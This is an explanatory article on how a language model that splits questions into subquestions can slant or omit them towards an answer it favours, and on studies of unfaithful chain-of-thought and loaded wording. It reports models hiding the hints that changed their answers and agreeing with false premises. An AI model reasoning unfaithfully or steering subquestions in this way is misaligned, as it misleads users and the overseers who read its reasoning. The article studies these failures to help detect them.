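# Leading subquestions in question decomposition by language models

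## How a model answers by splitting a question into subquestions

In question decomposition, a language model splits a hard question into simpler subquestions. The same model or another one answers them, and a last step combines the replies into an answer to the original question. This can give better answers than replying at once, and a person can check each small step. But if the model already leaned towards one answer, it may have written subquestions whose replies would support it.

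The *decomposer* is the model, or the single run of a model, that writes the subquestions. The *answerer* answers one subquestion. The *recomposer* reads the subquestions and their answers and gives the final answer. One model can fill all three roles in separate runs. The *favoured answer* is the one the decomposer leans towards before any subquestions are answered. It often comes from a *hint*, which is something in the prompt that pushes towards an answer without being evidence for it, such as a user's guess.

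### Reasoning that people can read

Decomposition is closely related to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few worked examples that included the intermediate steps, and the model then wrote such steps itself. With just eight examples, PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, set a record on a benchmark of maths word problems. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before answering.

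Splitting a question into subquestions is attractive for oversight as well as accuracy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a system reasons in human language, people can read the reasoning and look for an intent to misbehave. It also argues that on hard enough tasks a model has to use its written text as working memory, so some of its real reasoning must appear there. The paper concedes that the text is an incomplete record and may omit the reasoning that would reveal such an intent.

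This is why people want the reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. The judge can't detect the problem by reading more carefully, because human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, and prefer to measure faithfulness by degree.

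Chain-of-thought reasoning can fall short in at least two known ways, which Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) call biased reasoning and ignored reasoning in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. For biased reasoning, they cite Turpin and colleagues, who found models justifying answers that a bias had produced, without mentioning the bias. For ignored reasoning, they cite Lanham and colleagues, who cut the written reasoning short or added mistakes to it and found that the final answer often stayed the same, in which case it can hardly have depended much on the reasoning.

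More recent models still show the first fault. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. For hints that were a user's suggestion, the rate was 53.9%. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The study also used ordinary chains of thought, not lists of subquestions.

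### Why subquestions looked like a remedy

The idea of splitting up reasoning so that people can oversee it is older than chain-of-thought prompting. By May 2018, the non-profit Ought had built a project called Factored Cognition around it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the underlying hypothesis as the idea that tasks can be split into small, mostly independent subtasks. A person who can't check a whole forecast or literature review might still be able to check one small piece of it.

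In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at Ought wanted a model to describe the placebo used in a clinical trial, given the paper about the trial. One simple way to split the task is to find the most relevant section, then extract the placebo description from it. When the result is wrong, a developer can check the record to see whether the model picked the wrong section or misread the right one. By repeatedly finding and fixing the failing step, the team raised accuracy on held-out papers from 25% to 65%. The paper also cites experiments by Xie and colleagues (2022), in which people who could probe a model with subquestions got better at judging when it was correct.

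This is decent evidence that small steps help people find errors. But in Ought's system, the model made only occasional choices. A human developer designed the steps and had the correct answers to compare against. Neither is true when a model plans its own questions for a user who doesn't know the answer.

### Factored decomposition, step by step

Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model write the subquestions itself. They tested a single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. In their main method, *factored decomposition*, the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without the main question or the other subquestions. (A context is the text a model can see when it writes.) The model alternates between writing subquestions (decomposition) and answering them until it stops asking, then moves to the final stage, recomposition.

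The decomposer first writes an initial list of subquestions, given the main question, the answer choices, some instructions and a set of worked examples. One example asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer, and offers four surnames. The first subquestion asks which player holds the scoring record. The second asks who that player's wife is, with a placeholder for his name, and the third asks for her maiden name, with another placeholder.

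The instructions tell the decomposer to make every subquestion self-contained, because "someone else" will have to answer it without seeing the original problem. The decomposer must not write "the teacher" without making clear which teacher, and should quote whole passages where the answerer would need them. Because the answerer has only the subquestion to go on, the decomposer decides how to describe the situation and can slant the description.

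Each subquestion is then answered in isolation. The first round includes only subquestions without placeholders, so here an answerer receives the question about the scoring record and replies that LeBron James holds it. The answerer has its own general instructions and examples, but its context doesn't mention a wife or a maiden name. If it lacks the context to answer and can't make a reasonable guess, it should reply "Unknown". The paper's example is "What is the dog's name?", which nobody could answer without knowing which dog.

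The reply then goes back to the decomposer, which updates the list by copying, editing or removing each remaining subquestion. In the example, it fills the first placeholder, so the next subquestion becomes "Who is LeBron James's wife?" The reply is Savannah James. The last subquestion becomes one about her maiden name, and the reply is Brinson. The decomposer then writes a marker to show that it has enough information.

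The update gives the decomposer a good deal of control, because it uses the early replies to choose further subquestions and determines when to stop. Only answered subquestions go to the recomposer, so any that the decomposer drops before they are answered are left out.

At the end comes recomposition. If $q_i$ is a subquestion and $a_i$ its answer, the stated reasoning is the list of pairs

$$x = [(q_1, a_1), (q_2, a_2), \ldots, (q_n, a_n)].$$

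The recomposer reads the main question, the answer choices and $x$, and picks Brinson. Its instructions are to base its answer on the pairs and to "defer to them on all matters", on the ground that they have been selected for correctness. This is reasonable because the more the final answer depends on the pairs, the better they explain it. However, the recomposer is not allowed to object that the subquestions were badly chosen, and no other stage of the procedure reviews them.

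### Doing it all in one context

In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the method used for comparison, a single run of the model writes a subquestion, answers it immediately, and repeats this until it is done. The finished text is a similar list of short questions and answers, but the model has different text in its context while it answers. In the basketball example, the context still includes the main question and all four surnames when the model fills in the maiden name, along with any guess the user has added.

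| | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the subquestions | One run, which sees the main question | The decomposer, which sees the main question |
| What is in view when answering | The main question and everything written so far | One subquestion |
| How a hint can reach an answer | Directly, or through the subquestion | Through the subquestion |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought the single-context version might also help, because a biased set of questions and answers might be harder for a model to produce than a biased run of ordinary reasoning. They also expected the extra context to improve accuracy. When subquestions were answered in isolation, the decomposer sometimes failed to write ones that made sense on their own, and then asked them again without fixing them. Factored decomposition was still more resistant than the single-context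 version to a user's wrong suggestion, though not immune.

Systems in current use often fall somewhere between the two designs. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that search for sources and write up what they find, lists query planning as one of four key components. Query planning means turning a complex question into simpler sub-queries, either all at once, one after another, or as a branching tree. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent. When asked how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed, it plans subquestions about the date, the president, his wife and her birthday. Separate researcher agents look for the answers, and a verifier checks each proposed answer against its subquestion and the cited evidence. The researchers also receive relevant parts of the plan and earlier findings,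 so they are less isolated than the answerers in factored decomposition. The system also checks the plan for structural faults, such as circular dependencies, but this check would not catch a well-formed plan that is lopsided.

### The condition on which isolation depends

Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect isolation to reduce the influence of a biasing feature in the prompt on the reasoning "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features". Isolation hides the user's guess from the answerer, but the decomposer has already read it and can pass on its influence through the subquestions. The phrasing of a subquestion may be enough to do this, even if the guess isn't repeated word for word.

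A sample from the paper's appendix shows that phrasing can strongly affect the answer even when the user hasn't suggested one. The main question was when you should watch out for vampires, and one of the choices was that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. In the factored run, all four subquestions asked about vampires "according to common folklore and mythology". The first reply was that they do not exist, which should have settled the main question. But the last subquestion still asked when, given the folklore, you should watch out for them. The reply was "During a new moon", and the recomposer chose the option about dark places. The main question presupposed that vampires exist, and the subquestions carried that assumption into contexts where the answerer could not see where it came from. One sample can't show how often this happens, but it does show that answering a subquestion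 in a fresh context doesn't protect against assumptions in the subquestion itself.

### A running example: the cycle lane on Mill Street

Suppose a user asks, "Did the new cycle lane cause the fall in sales on Mill Street?", and adds that they think it did. The added remark is a hint that gives the decomposer information about the user's belief but not about the street. Here are six fair subquestions, with their true answers.

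| Subquestion | True answer | Effect on the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Did sales on Mill Street fall after the cycle lane opened? | Yes | Supports it |
| Do shopkeepers on Mill Street report losing customers who used to drive there? | Yes | Supports it |
| Did sales also fall on similar streets without a cycle lane? | Yes | Counts against it |
| Did the fall in sales on Mill Street begin before the cycle lane opened? | Yes | Counts against it |
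| Did foot traffic on Mill Street hold up after the cycle lane opened? | Yes | Counts against it |
| Did a supermarket open near Mill Street around the time sales fell? | Yes | Counts against it |

None of the six answers is enough on its own to show whether the lane caused the fall in sales. Sales can begin to fall before a lane opens and then fall faster because of it, and the shopkeepers may be right that they have lost customers who drive. Together, though, the answers suggest that the lane was not the main cause, because the street was already losing trade, streets without a lane lost trade too, and the supermarket could also explain the fall. The recomposer's answer to the user, based on all six pairs, should be that the lane probably does not explain the fall, though some shops may have lost customers because of it.

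A decomposer that favors the user's view might instead generate the subquestion "How much trade has Mill Street lost because of the cycle lane?", which assumes the lane caused a loss and asks only for the amount. Or it might generate only the first two subquestions in the table, unchanged, and pass on two true answers that both suggest the lane is the cause.

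## What makes a subquestion leading

Under Australia's Evidence Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), a question is leading if it directly or indirectly suggests a particular answer, or if it assumes a fact that the parties dispute and that the witness has not yet given evidence about. "Isn't it clear that the cycle lane harmed trade on Mill Street?" suggests an answer. "How much trade has Mill Street lost because of the cycle lane?" assumes the disputed fact that the lane harmed trade.

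Leading questions are different from yes/no questions, though people often equate the two. vLex's *Leading Questions*, from a treatise on American evidence law, gives "Do you go to law school?" as an example of a yes/no question that isn't leading. CLIC's *Examination in chief*, a Hong Kong legal guide, classes the open question "what vehicle were you driving last night?" as leading because it suggests that the witness was driving.

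In decomposition, a subquestion is leading if its wording raises the chance of a reply that supports the favoured answer, whatever the facts are. This definition covers both of the Australian grounds, and it depends on the wording's effect, which people can measure.

### What a question takes for granted

A *presupposition* is something that a question takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many ordinary words that introduce presuppositions, such as "stop", "know" and "the". For example, if the question is "Has Mill Street stopped losing trade to the cycle lane?", "yes" means that the loss is over and "no" means that it continues. Both answers imply that the lane did take trade at some point.

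The usual test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence and check what both versions imply. "Mill Street has stopped losing trade to the lane" and "Mill Street has not stopped losing trade to the lane" both imply that there was a loss, so the loss is a presupposition. The negation of "The lane cut sales by a tenth" leaves open whether the lane cut sales at all, so "Did the lane cut sales by a tenth?" doesn't presuppose a cut, though it may well suggest one.

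A "how much" question has no obvious negation, so a reviewer has to recast it as a statement before applying the test. "It was £50,000 that Mill Street lost because of the lane" becomes "It wasn't £50,000 that Mill Street lost because of the lane", which still implies a loss. Some inferences also survive negation without being clear presuppositions. In the encyclopedia's example, "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that they haven't. It's therefore safer to try the sentence as a question and after "if", as well as with "not".

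Philosophers disagree about what presuppositions are. For P. F. Strawson, one sentence presupposes another if the second has to be true for the first to be either true or false. *Presupposition* (Rumfitt, 1998) gives the example "Kepler died in misery", which in this sense presupposes that Kepler existed. If the lane took no trade, then on Strawson's view neither "yes" nor "no" correctly answers the question of whether Mill Street has stopped losing trade.

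Robert Stalnaker argued that speakers, rather than sentences, presuppose things. A speaker presupposes what they expect to be in the common ground, the information that everyone in the conversation already shares. The same words can therefore be fine in one conversation and faulty in another. This account fits factored decomposition better than a sentence-based one because the decomposer and the answerer share so little background.

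Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, used the term *accommodation* for the way an assumption passes from speaker to listener. If someone says "All Fred's children are asleep" to a listener who didn't know that Fred had children, the listener normally adds that fact and carries on. In Lewis's rule, a missing presupposition comes into existence when someone says something that requires it, within limits and provided that nobody objects.

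An answerer can reject the premise of a leading subquestion, for example by replying that the lane hasn't reduced trade on Mill Street. Experiments are needed to show how often models do this. But an answerer that sees only one subquestion has little information with which to dispute the premise, and replying "Unknown" does not deny it.

Leading subquestions may also mislead the recomposer. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed that people who overhear a leading question infer that the questioner had some evidence for asking it, and so treat the question as evidence. The recomposer is in the same position because it reads the subquestions along with the replies. Their theory was about people, however, and a model may not make the same inference.

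### Loaded wording, omission and biased choice

A decomposer can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. *Loaded wording* is the fault described so far, where a subquestion suggests an answer or assumes something in dispute. A reviewer who knows what is in dispute can find it by reading the subquestion on its own.

*Omitted considerations*, by contrast, can't be detected by examining each subquestion on its own. The two Mill Street subquestions that support the user are both fair, and they do no harm in the full list of six. But the same subquestions could also appear in a one-sided set, so the reviewer has to look at the whole set and know what else it could have included.

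Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, measured something close to this. They had models break claims into questions, then had another model judge whether the questions, singly or together, covered each part of the claim. Coverage was about 89% with OpenAI's o4-mini. The score rightly applies to the whole set of questions, but it compares the set only with the parts of the claim. The supermarket is not part of the claim that the cycle lane caused the fall in sales, so a set could cover every part of that claim and still leave out everything that counts against it.

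*Biased choice* means that the decomposer picks subquestions according to which side it expects the answers to support. This often causes omissions, but either fault can occur without the other. If a decomposer with room for only two of the six subquestions picked at random, it would pick exactly the two that support the user one time in fifteen. That set would omit important questions even though the choice was unbiased.

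Conversely, a decomposer could cover all six topics and still choose biased subquestions. It might ask about sales in the one week when roadworks closed the street, about foot traffic on the quietest morning, and about the one similar street where trade held up. Each is a reasonable question with a true answer. A reader can detect the bias only by comparing several of the subquestions and seeing that they all favor the same conclusion. How much these true answers can mislead depends on how likely each would be if the user were wrong.

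### Measuring the slant of a wording

There is a direct way to measure loaded wording. Keep the facts and the answerer fixed, reverse the slant of the question, and see how far the chance of a "yes" moves. If $w^{+}$ is the wording that slants towards the favoured answer, $w^{-}$ the wording that slants away from it, and $F$ the facts available to the answerer, the slant is

$$S = P(\text{yes} \mid w^{+}, F) - P(\text{yes} \mid w^{-}, F).$$

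If the wording makes no difference, $S$ is zero. The formula assumes that "yes" supports the favoured answer under both wordings, which is easy to break by accident. The table shows four wordings about Mill Street, with invented figures for a model that would be evenly split on the facts. Slanted wording moves this model by 10 percentage points in either direction. Separately, the model is 15 points less likely to say "yes" to any question.

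| Wording | Slant | Reply that supports the user | Chance of that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isn't it clear that the lane harmed trade? | Towards the user's view | Yes | 45% |
| Is it really plausible that the lane harmed trade? | Against it | Yes | 25% |
| Is it really plausible that the lane left trade unharmed? | Towards the user's view | No | 75% |
| Isn't it clear that the lane left trade unharmed? | Against it | No | 55% |

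The top two rows differ only in slant, as do the bottom two, and each pair correctly shows a shift of 20 points. Comparing the two "Isn't it clear" questions is misleading, even though they look like opposites. It gives 45% against 55%, as if slanting a question towards the user's view made the model less likely to agree with that view. This happens because the model's bias against answering "yes" outweighs the effect of the slant. Averaging the results from both pairs is a good precaution.

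Some language models do have a habit of favoring "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question raised the number of replies equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports how 16 models answered when asked whether an action was wise, and when the wording was reversed in three ways. Five of the models responded to the content, saying "yes" to 19–36% of the questions about whether an action was wise and 75–90% of those about whether it was unwise or a mistake. Four others switched from cautious to incautious under all three reversals, so their caution had been a preference for one reply.

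The result of comparing a slanted wording with a neutral one depends on which neutral wording is used. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which covers 106 models, reports that the same models looked mostly resistant to a user's opinion under one neutral wording and balanced under another. It recommends comparing different cues in the same sentence, such as "maybe?" and "right?". The models also agreed more with users who sounded unsure than with users who sought agreement. A wording that looks leading to a person can therefore push a model the other way. $S$ is then negative, and the wording isn't leading for that model by the definition used here.

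In court, too, the effect of a leading question depends on who answers it. California allows lawyers to ask their own expert witnesses leading questions, and Advocate Magazine's *Three thoughts on direct examination* suggests that this is because experts know their subjects too well for a lawyer's suggestion to change their testimony. Similarly, a subquestion's slant measured on one model may be much larger or smaller on another.

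The test works best where the facts leave some doubt. If the evidence is overwhelming, the reply will be the same under any wording, and $S$ will be close to zero even for a badly loaded question. The test should also cover both cases where the lane harmed trade and cases where it didn't, because a leading question raises the rate of "yes" whatever the facts. A clearer question can raise the rate where "yes" is true and lower it where it is false, which is an improvement. For "how much" questions, the tester can count the replies that accept there was a loss.

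### Hard cases on Mill Street

The question "When did sales on Mill Street begin to fall?" presupposes that sales fell. They did, and nobody disputes it, so the question isn't leading under the Australian definition. The New South Wales Evidence Act (1995) also permits leading questions on matters that are not in dispute. Sales began to fall before the lane opened, so the true answer counts against the user.

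A subquestion can be leading even if its premise is true. An example is "Given that shopkeepers report losing customers who drove, did the lane cause the fall in sales?" An answerer that sees nothing else will lean towards "yes", and to some extent it should, because the report is evidence. The question is leading because the decomposer included this fact but left out the supermarket and the steady foot traffic. A reader would need to know the missing facts to notice the omission.

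Follow-up questions have to build on earlier answers, so once a reply has established that sales fell, it's reasonable to ask when the fall began. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the linguist Lauri Karttunen explains this by saying that listeners judge each part of a sentence against a local context, which includes whatever came just before. On this account, "Fred has children, and all Fred's children are asleep" sounds normal because the first clause has already established that Fred has children. The Australian definition similarly allows a question to assume facts on which the witness has already given evidence.

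But the follow-up must not assume more than the reply established. "Yes, sales fell after the lane opened" doesn't justify "Why did the lane reduce sales?", which treats a sequence of events as cause and effect. In factored decomposition, the answerer can't detect this because it isn't given the earlier reply. Even the basketball example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues makes a small unsupported assumption. "Who is LeBron James's wife?" presupposes that he has one, which no earlier reply had established. The assumption came from the main question and happened to be true.

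Subquestions sometimes inherit a false assumption unintentionally. Roy Dipta and Ferraro give the claim that a Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928, which a model might turn into a question about which Bollywood film won. The first Oscars were in 1929. They suggest asking first whether there was an Oscar in 1928, then, if there was, whether a Bollywood film won it, and only then which one. If the favoured answer is that the claim is true, asking only which film won is leading, even if unintentionally, because any film title given in reply would support the claim.

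A subquestion with a false presupposition isn't leading if it works against the favoured answer. Suppose a decomposer favours the cycle lane as the explanation but generates the subquestion "How much trade did the supermarket take from Mill Street?" If the supermarket took none, the question is loaded and needs fixing, but it isn't leading, because it suggests that the supermarket was responsible.

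A subquestion can repeat the user's guess without presupposing it. "Did the cycle lane cause the fall in sales?" presupposes only that sales fell, since the negation, "The lane did not cause the fall", still implies that they did. A decomposer can hardly test an idea without mentioning it. Repeating the whole main question is a separate problem, because it defeats the purpose of splitting the question up. Adding "as the user believes" to the subquestion still presupposes nothing about the cause, but it reveals the user's opinion to the answerer, which isolation was supposed to prevent. A tester could measure the effect by replacing the phrase with "which the user doubts".

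### Questions that look for confirmation

Suppose a decomposer's working hypothesis is that the cycle lane caused the fall in sales, and it generates the subquestion "Did sales also fall on other streets where a cycle lane opened?" This subquestion checks places where sales should have fallen if the hypothesis is right. Klayman and Ha (1987) showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* why such a test isn't necessarily biased.

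They began with an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. People saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "increasing by 2" and tried triples such as 6, 8, 10. The true rule was "increasing numbers", so every triple that fitted their guess also fitted the rule, and testing only such triples could not show them that they were wrong. Wason saw this as a bias towards confirmation.

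Klayman and Ha call this a *positive test*, one that examines a case where the hypothesis predicts a "yes", as opposed to a *negative test*, where it predicts a "no". Positive tests failed in Wason's experiment because the guess was narrower than the rule. If the rule had been "three even numbers", someone who tried 1, 3, 5 to support "increasing by 2" would have got a "no" and learned that the guess was wrong. So someone can choose a case that fits a hypothesis and still be trying to refute it.

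Positive tests are often the better way to find a counterexample. Imagine 1,000 shopping streets, of which 100 have a new cycle lane and 100 have seen a sharp fall in sales, with 40 streets in both groups. The hypothesis is that falls happen on the streets with new lanes and nowhere else. There are 60 counterexamples among the 100 streets with lanes, so a positive test finds one 60% of the time. There are also 60 counterexamples among the 900 streets without lanes, where a negative test finds one less than 7% of the time. In general, if the hypothesis predicts about as many cases as really occur, and $p$ is the share of all cases in which they occur, then

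$$\frac{\text{chance that a positive test refutes}}{\text{chance that a negative test refutes}} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Here that is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine. Positive tests have the advantage whenever $p$ is below one half, which Klayman and Ha argue is true of most things people want to explain. The advantage disappears when the hypothesis is too narrow. In *FalsifyBench*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) deliberately built games for language models where this happens, so heavy use of positive tests is a weakness there but might not be elsewhere.

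The subquestion about other streets with lanes is fair because its answer could be "no", which would count against the user. The decomposer would show bias if it asked only subquestions of this kind, or dropped those whose answers it expected to count against the user.

Some questions can't refute the hypothesis they are meant to test. In a well-known set of experiments, people asked to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts accept the premise too and give much the same answers as extroverts. Klayman and Ha attribute this choice to mistaking an uninformative question for an informative one. Someone testing a hunch about introversion might also naturally ask "Are you shy?", which can be answered yes or no.

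An uninformative subquestion about Mill Street might be "Do some drivers avoid Mill Street now?" If a few drivers would avoid it whether or not the lane caused the fall in sales, a "yes" is equally probable on both views. That "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the recomposer's opinion unchanged. The question isn't leading, because rewording it wouldn't change the reply, and it does harm only if the recomposer counts the "yes" as evidence that the lane caused the fall. Loaded wording can make an informative question uninformative in the same way. "Did the lane cost Mill Street any trade?" can be answered yes or no, but if asked "How much trade did the lane cost Mill Street?", an answerer that accepts the premise will give an amount whether or not the lane caused the fall.

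### Whether intent matters

The California Evidence Code (1965) defines a leading question as one that suggests "the answer that the examining party desires". The Australian definition does not mention desires. Whether a definition for language models should include what the decomposer was trying to do is an open question.

There is a decent case for including the decomposer's aim in the definition. Accidental mistakes should vary in direction and partly cancel out over many subquestions, while a decomposer that is working towards a particular answer will err in the same direction each time. The two also need different remedies. Rewording a subquestion fixes an accidental mistake, but a decomposer working towards an answer could use the new wording and start leaving out subquestions instead.

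The case against requiring intent is stronger. The answerer sees only the words, so their effect on it doesn't depend on the intent behind them. Intent is also very hard to establish in a model. Young found that models often didn't mention the hint that had changed their answer, so their stated reasons are poor evidence of what they were trying to do. Even the Californian wording may require less inference about intent than it seems to, because a judge can usually tell which answer a lawyer wants from which side the lawyer is on.

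The favoured answer plays the same role in decomposition. A tester can change the hint, run the decomposer again and see whether the slant changes to match. Suppose the user now says that they blame the supermarket. If "How much trade has Mill Street lost because of the cycle lane?" becomes a question about how much trade the supermarket took, the hint was influencing the wording. If the decomposer still asks how much the lane took, the slant more likely comes from the main question, which names the lane. The tester can draw either conclusion without settling what the model intended.

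## How loaded wording changes the answers a model gives

A leading subquestion does harm only if the answerer goes along with it. In factored decomposition, the answerer sees little besides the subquestion, so the risk depends heavily on how much wording alone can change a model's answer. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked a model loaded questions directly, as a user would. An isolated answerer is in a similar position, though a decomposer might load its questions more subtly or less often than a researcher does.

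### Questions that assume something false

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five queries each, which assume the claim with increasing strength. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the neutral query asks the model to verify it. The mild query says the user has come across the claim and asks to hear more. The third, which the paper calls unequivocal, presents the claim as widely accepted and asks for further evidence. The last two ask for an article or a report confirming it. The researchers used GPT-OSS 20B, also one of the models they tested, to classify each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or doing neither. Its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 397.

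With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims when averaged over all five strengths, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. The first three levels are a better guide to subquestions, because a decomposer is unlikely to request a report confirming that the cycle lane harmed trade. The table gives the share of false claims each model failed to challenge, counting noncommittal responses as failures.

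| Model, with reasoning on | Neutral | Mild | Unequivocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21.2% | 31.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20.0% | 28.6% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 21.1% | 29.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 20.8% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.8% | 23.6% |

The failures in the neutral column happened without any loaded wording, so the wording accounts only for the increase of 8 to 15 percentage points from left to right. The same change of wording also made the models 6 to 14 points more likely to agree with true claims. It therefore pushed them towards agreement whether or not a claim was true, which is what makes a question leading.

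All six models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. Most of the claims came from a game that rewarded players for writing deceptive ones, so they are probably harder to recognize as false than an ordinary false premise. But the mild and unequivocal queries state their assumption openly. A model might be less likely to examine an assumption that is only implied, as in "How much trade has Mill Street lost because of the cycle lane?"

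Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points compared with the same models answering without it. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning, and in 43% it had selected supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misstated facts in its reasoning. This is a problem for decomposition if the recomposer gets only the final reply to each subquestion, because it doesn't see the doubts the answerer expressed while reasoning.

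### When the model knows better

The models may not have known that the claims were false. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, checked for this by asking about the same facts directly. Their questions, all in German, concerned the positions of four German parties. In the direct questions, they asked whether it was true that a party held some position. In the loaded questions, they asked, for example, whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. The word "discovered" presupposes that the CDU/CSU wanted this, which was false.

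The models were GPT-4o, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024 and now old. Seven annotators recorded whether each reply to a loaded question accepted the false premise, rejected it or was too imprecise to classify. An "I don't know" reply counted as a rejection.

| Model | Direct questions answered correctly | Accepted the false premise | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 41.4% | 38.1% |
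| Mistral 7B | 61.6% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 31.3% | 20.7% |

Llama did no better than guessing on the direct questions, so its results show little about the effect of wording. GPT-4o's results are more informative. The researchers asked six direct questions about each fact, three with the correct answer "yes" and three with "no", and asked each loaded question three times. When GPT-4o answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the false premise all three times for only 53% of the loaded questions. When it answered four or five correctly, the most common result was that it accepted the premise all three times.

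An answerer might deny that a cycle lane reduced trade when asked directly, but accept the premise of "Did shopkeepers notice that the cycle lane had reduced trade?" The second question is about what shopkeepers noticed, and it presupposes the disputed claim. A developer can't rule out this failure by choosing an answerer with good knowledge of the subject.

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, tested a milder slant. They reworded questions to lean one way or the other, for example by asking what evidence supports or challenges the view that small doses of MSG are harmful. Their models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, are small and old. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, average accuracy barely changed. Mistral got 62% right with the original wording and 60% with each slanted version. But it got only 56% of the questions right under all three wordings, so the slant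 changed which questions it got wrong more than how many. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, Llama got between 43% and 52% right under each wording, but only 4% right under all three. Some of this variation might also appear if the models answered the same wording repeatedly, so the slant may not account for all of it.

Having several copies of a model discuss the question did not fix the problem. When four copies of Mistral debated over two rounds, the share of TruthfulQA questions they got right under every wording fell from 30% to 12%. An answerer that settles a loaded subquestion by majority vote could easily have the same problem, since every vote starts from the same wording. *FramingQA* (2026), which tests nine open models on law, medicine, finance and robotic simulations, also reports that a model can be accurate under each wording and still change its answers between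 wordings.

### Questions push less than statements

A decomposer writes questions, and this may limit the damage. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compared how strongly questions, statements and commands move a model when none of them adds any facts. They took a neutral question, such as whether video games make kids smarter, and added a short push before the model answered. The push could be a statement ("It is certainly the case"), a command to consider that it is certainly the case, or a leading question ("Isn't it certainly the case?"). Each had a twin that pushed the other way. If $A$ is one of the two possible answers, the score is

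$$\text{SWAY} = \log_{10} \frac{P(A \mid \text{push towards } A) + \tau}{P(A \mid \text{push away from } A) + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the direction of the push made no difference. A score of 0.3 means that the model chose $A$ twice as often when pushed towards it, and a score of 1 means ten times as often. Below zero, the model moved against the push.

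The slant $S$ defined earlier is the difference between two probabilities, while SWAY is based on their ratio, so an effect can be large on one measure and small on the other. A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 10% to 100% both score 1 on SWAY, though the first is 9 percentage points and the second is 90. Extreme scores need care. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 for one command, a ratio of nearly a million to one. With 500 test items, a score that high is possible only if the model never chose $A$ when pushed away from it, which leaves only $\tau$ in the denominator.

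The six models were Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3, Gemma 3 4B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer versions of several have since come out. The table takes their scores on contested yes/no questions, for pushes that expressed certainty, and converts them back into ratios. A figure of 2 means the model said "yes" twice as often when pushed towards "yes" as when pushed towards "no".

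| Model | Leading question | Statement | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.3 | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.7 | 18.7 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 15.1 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A leading question affected the first three models less than a statement or a command did, but it still made them answer "yes" about two to three times as often. There were exceptions. For example, when Gemma had to pick the better of two written answers, the leading question that expressed certainty influenced its choice more than the matching statement or command did.

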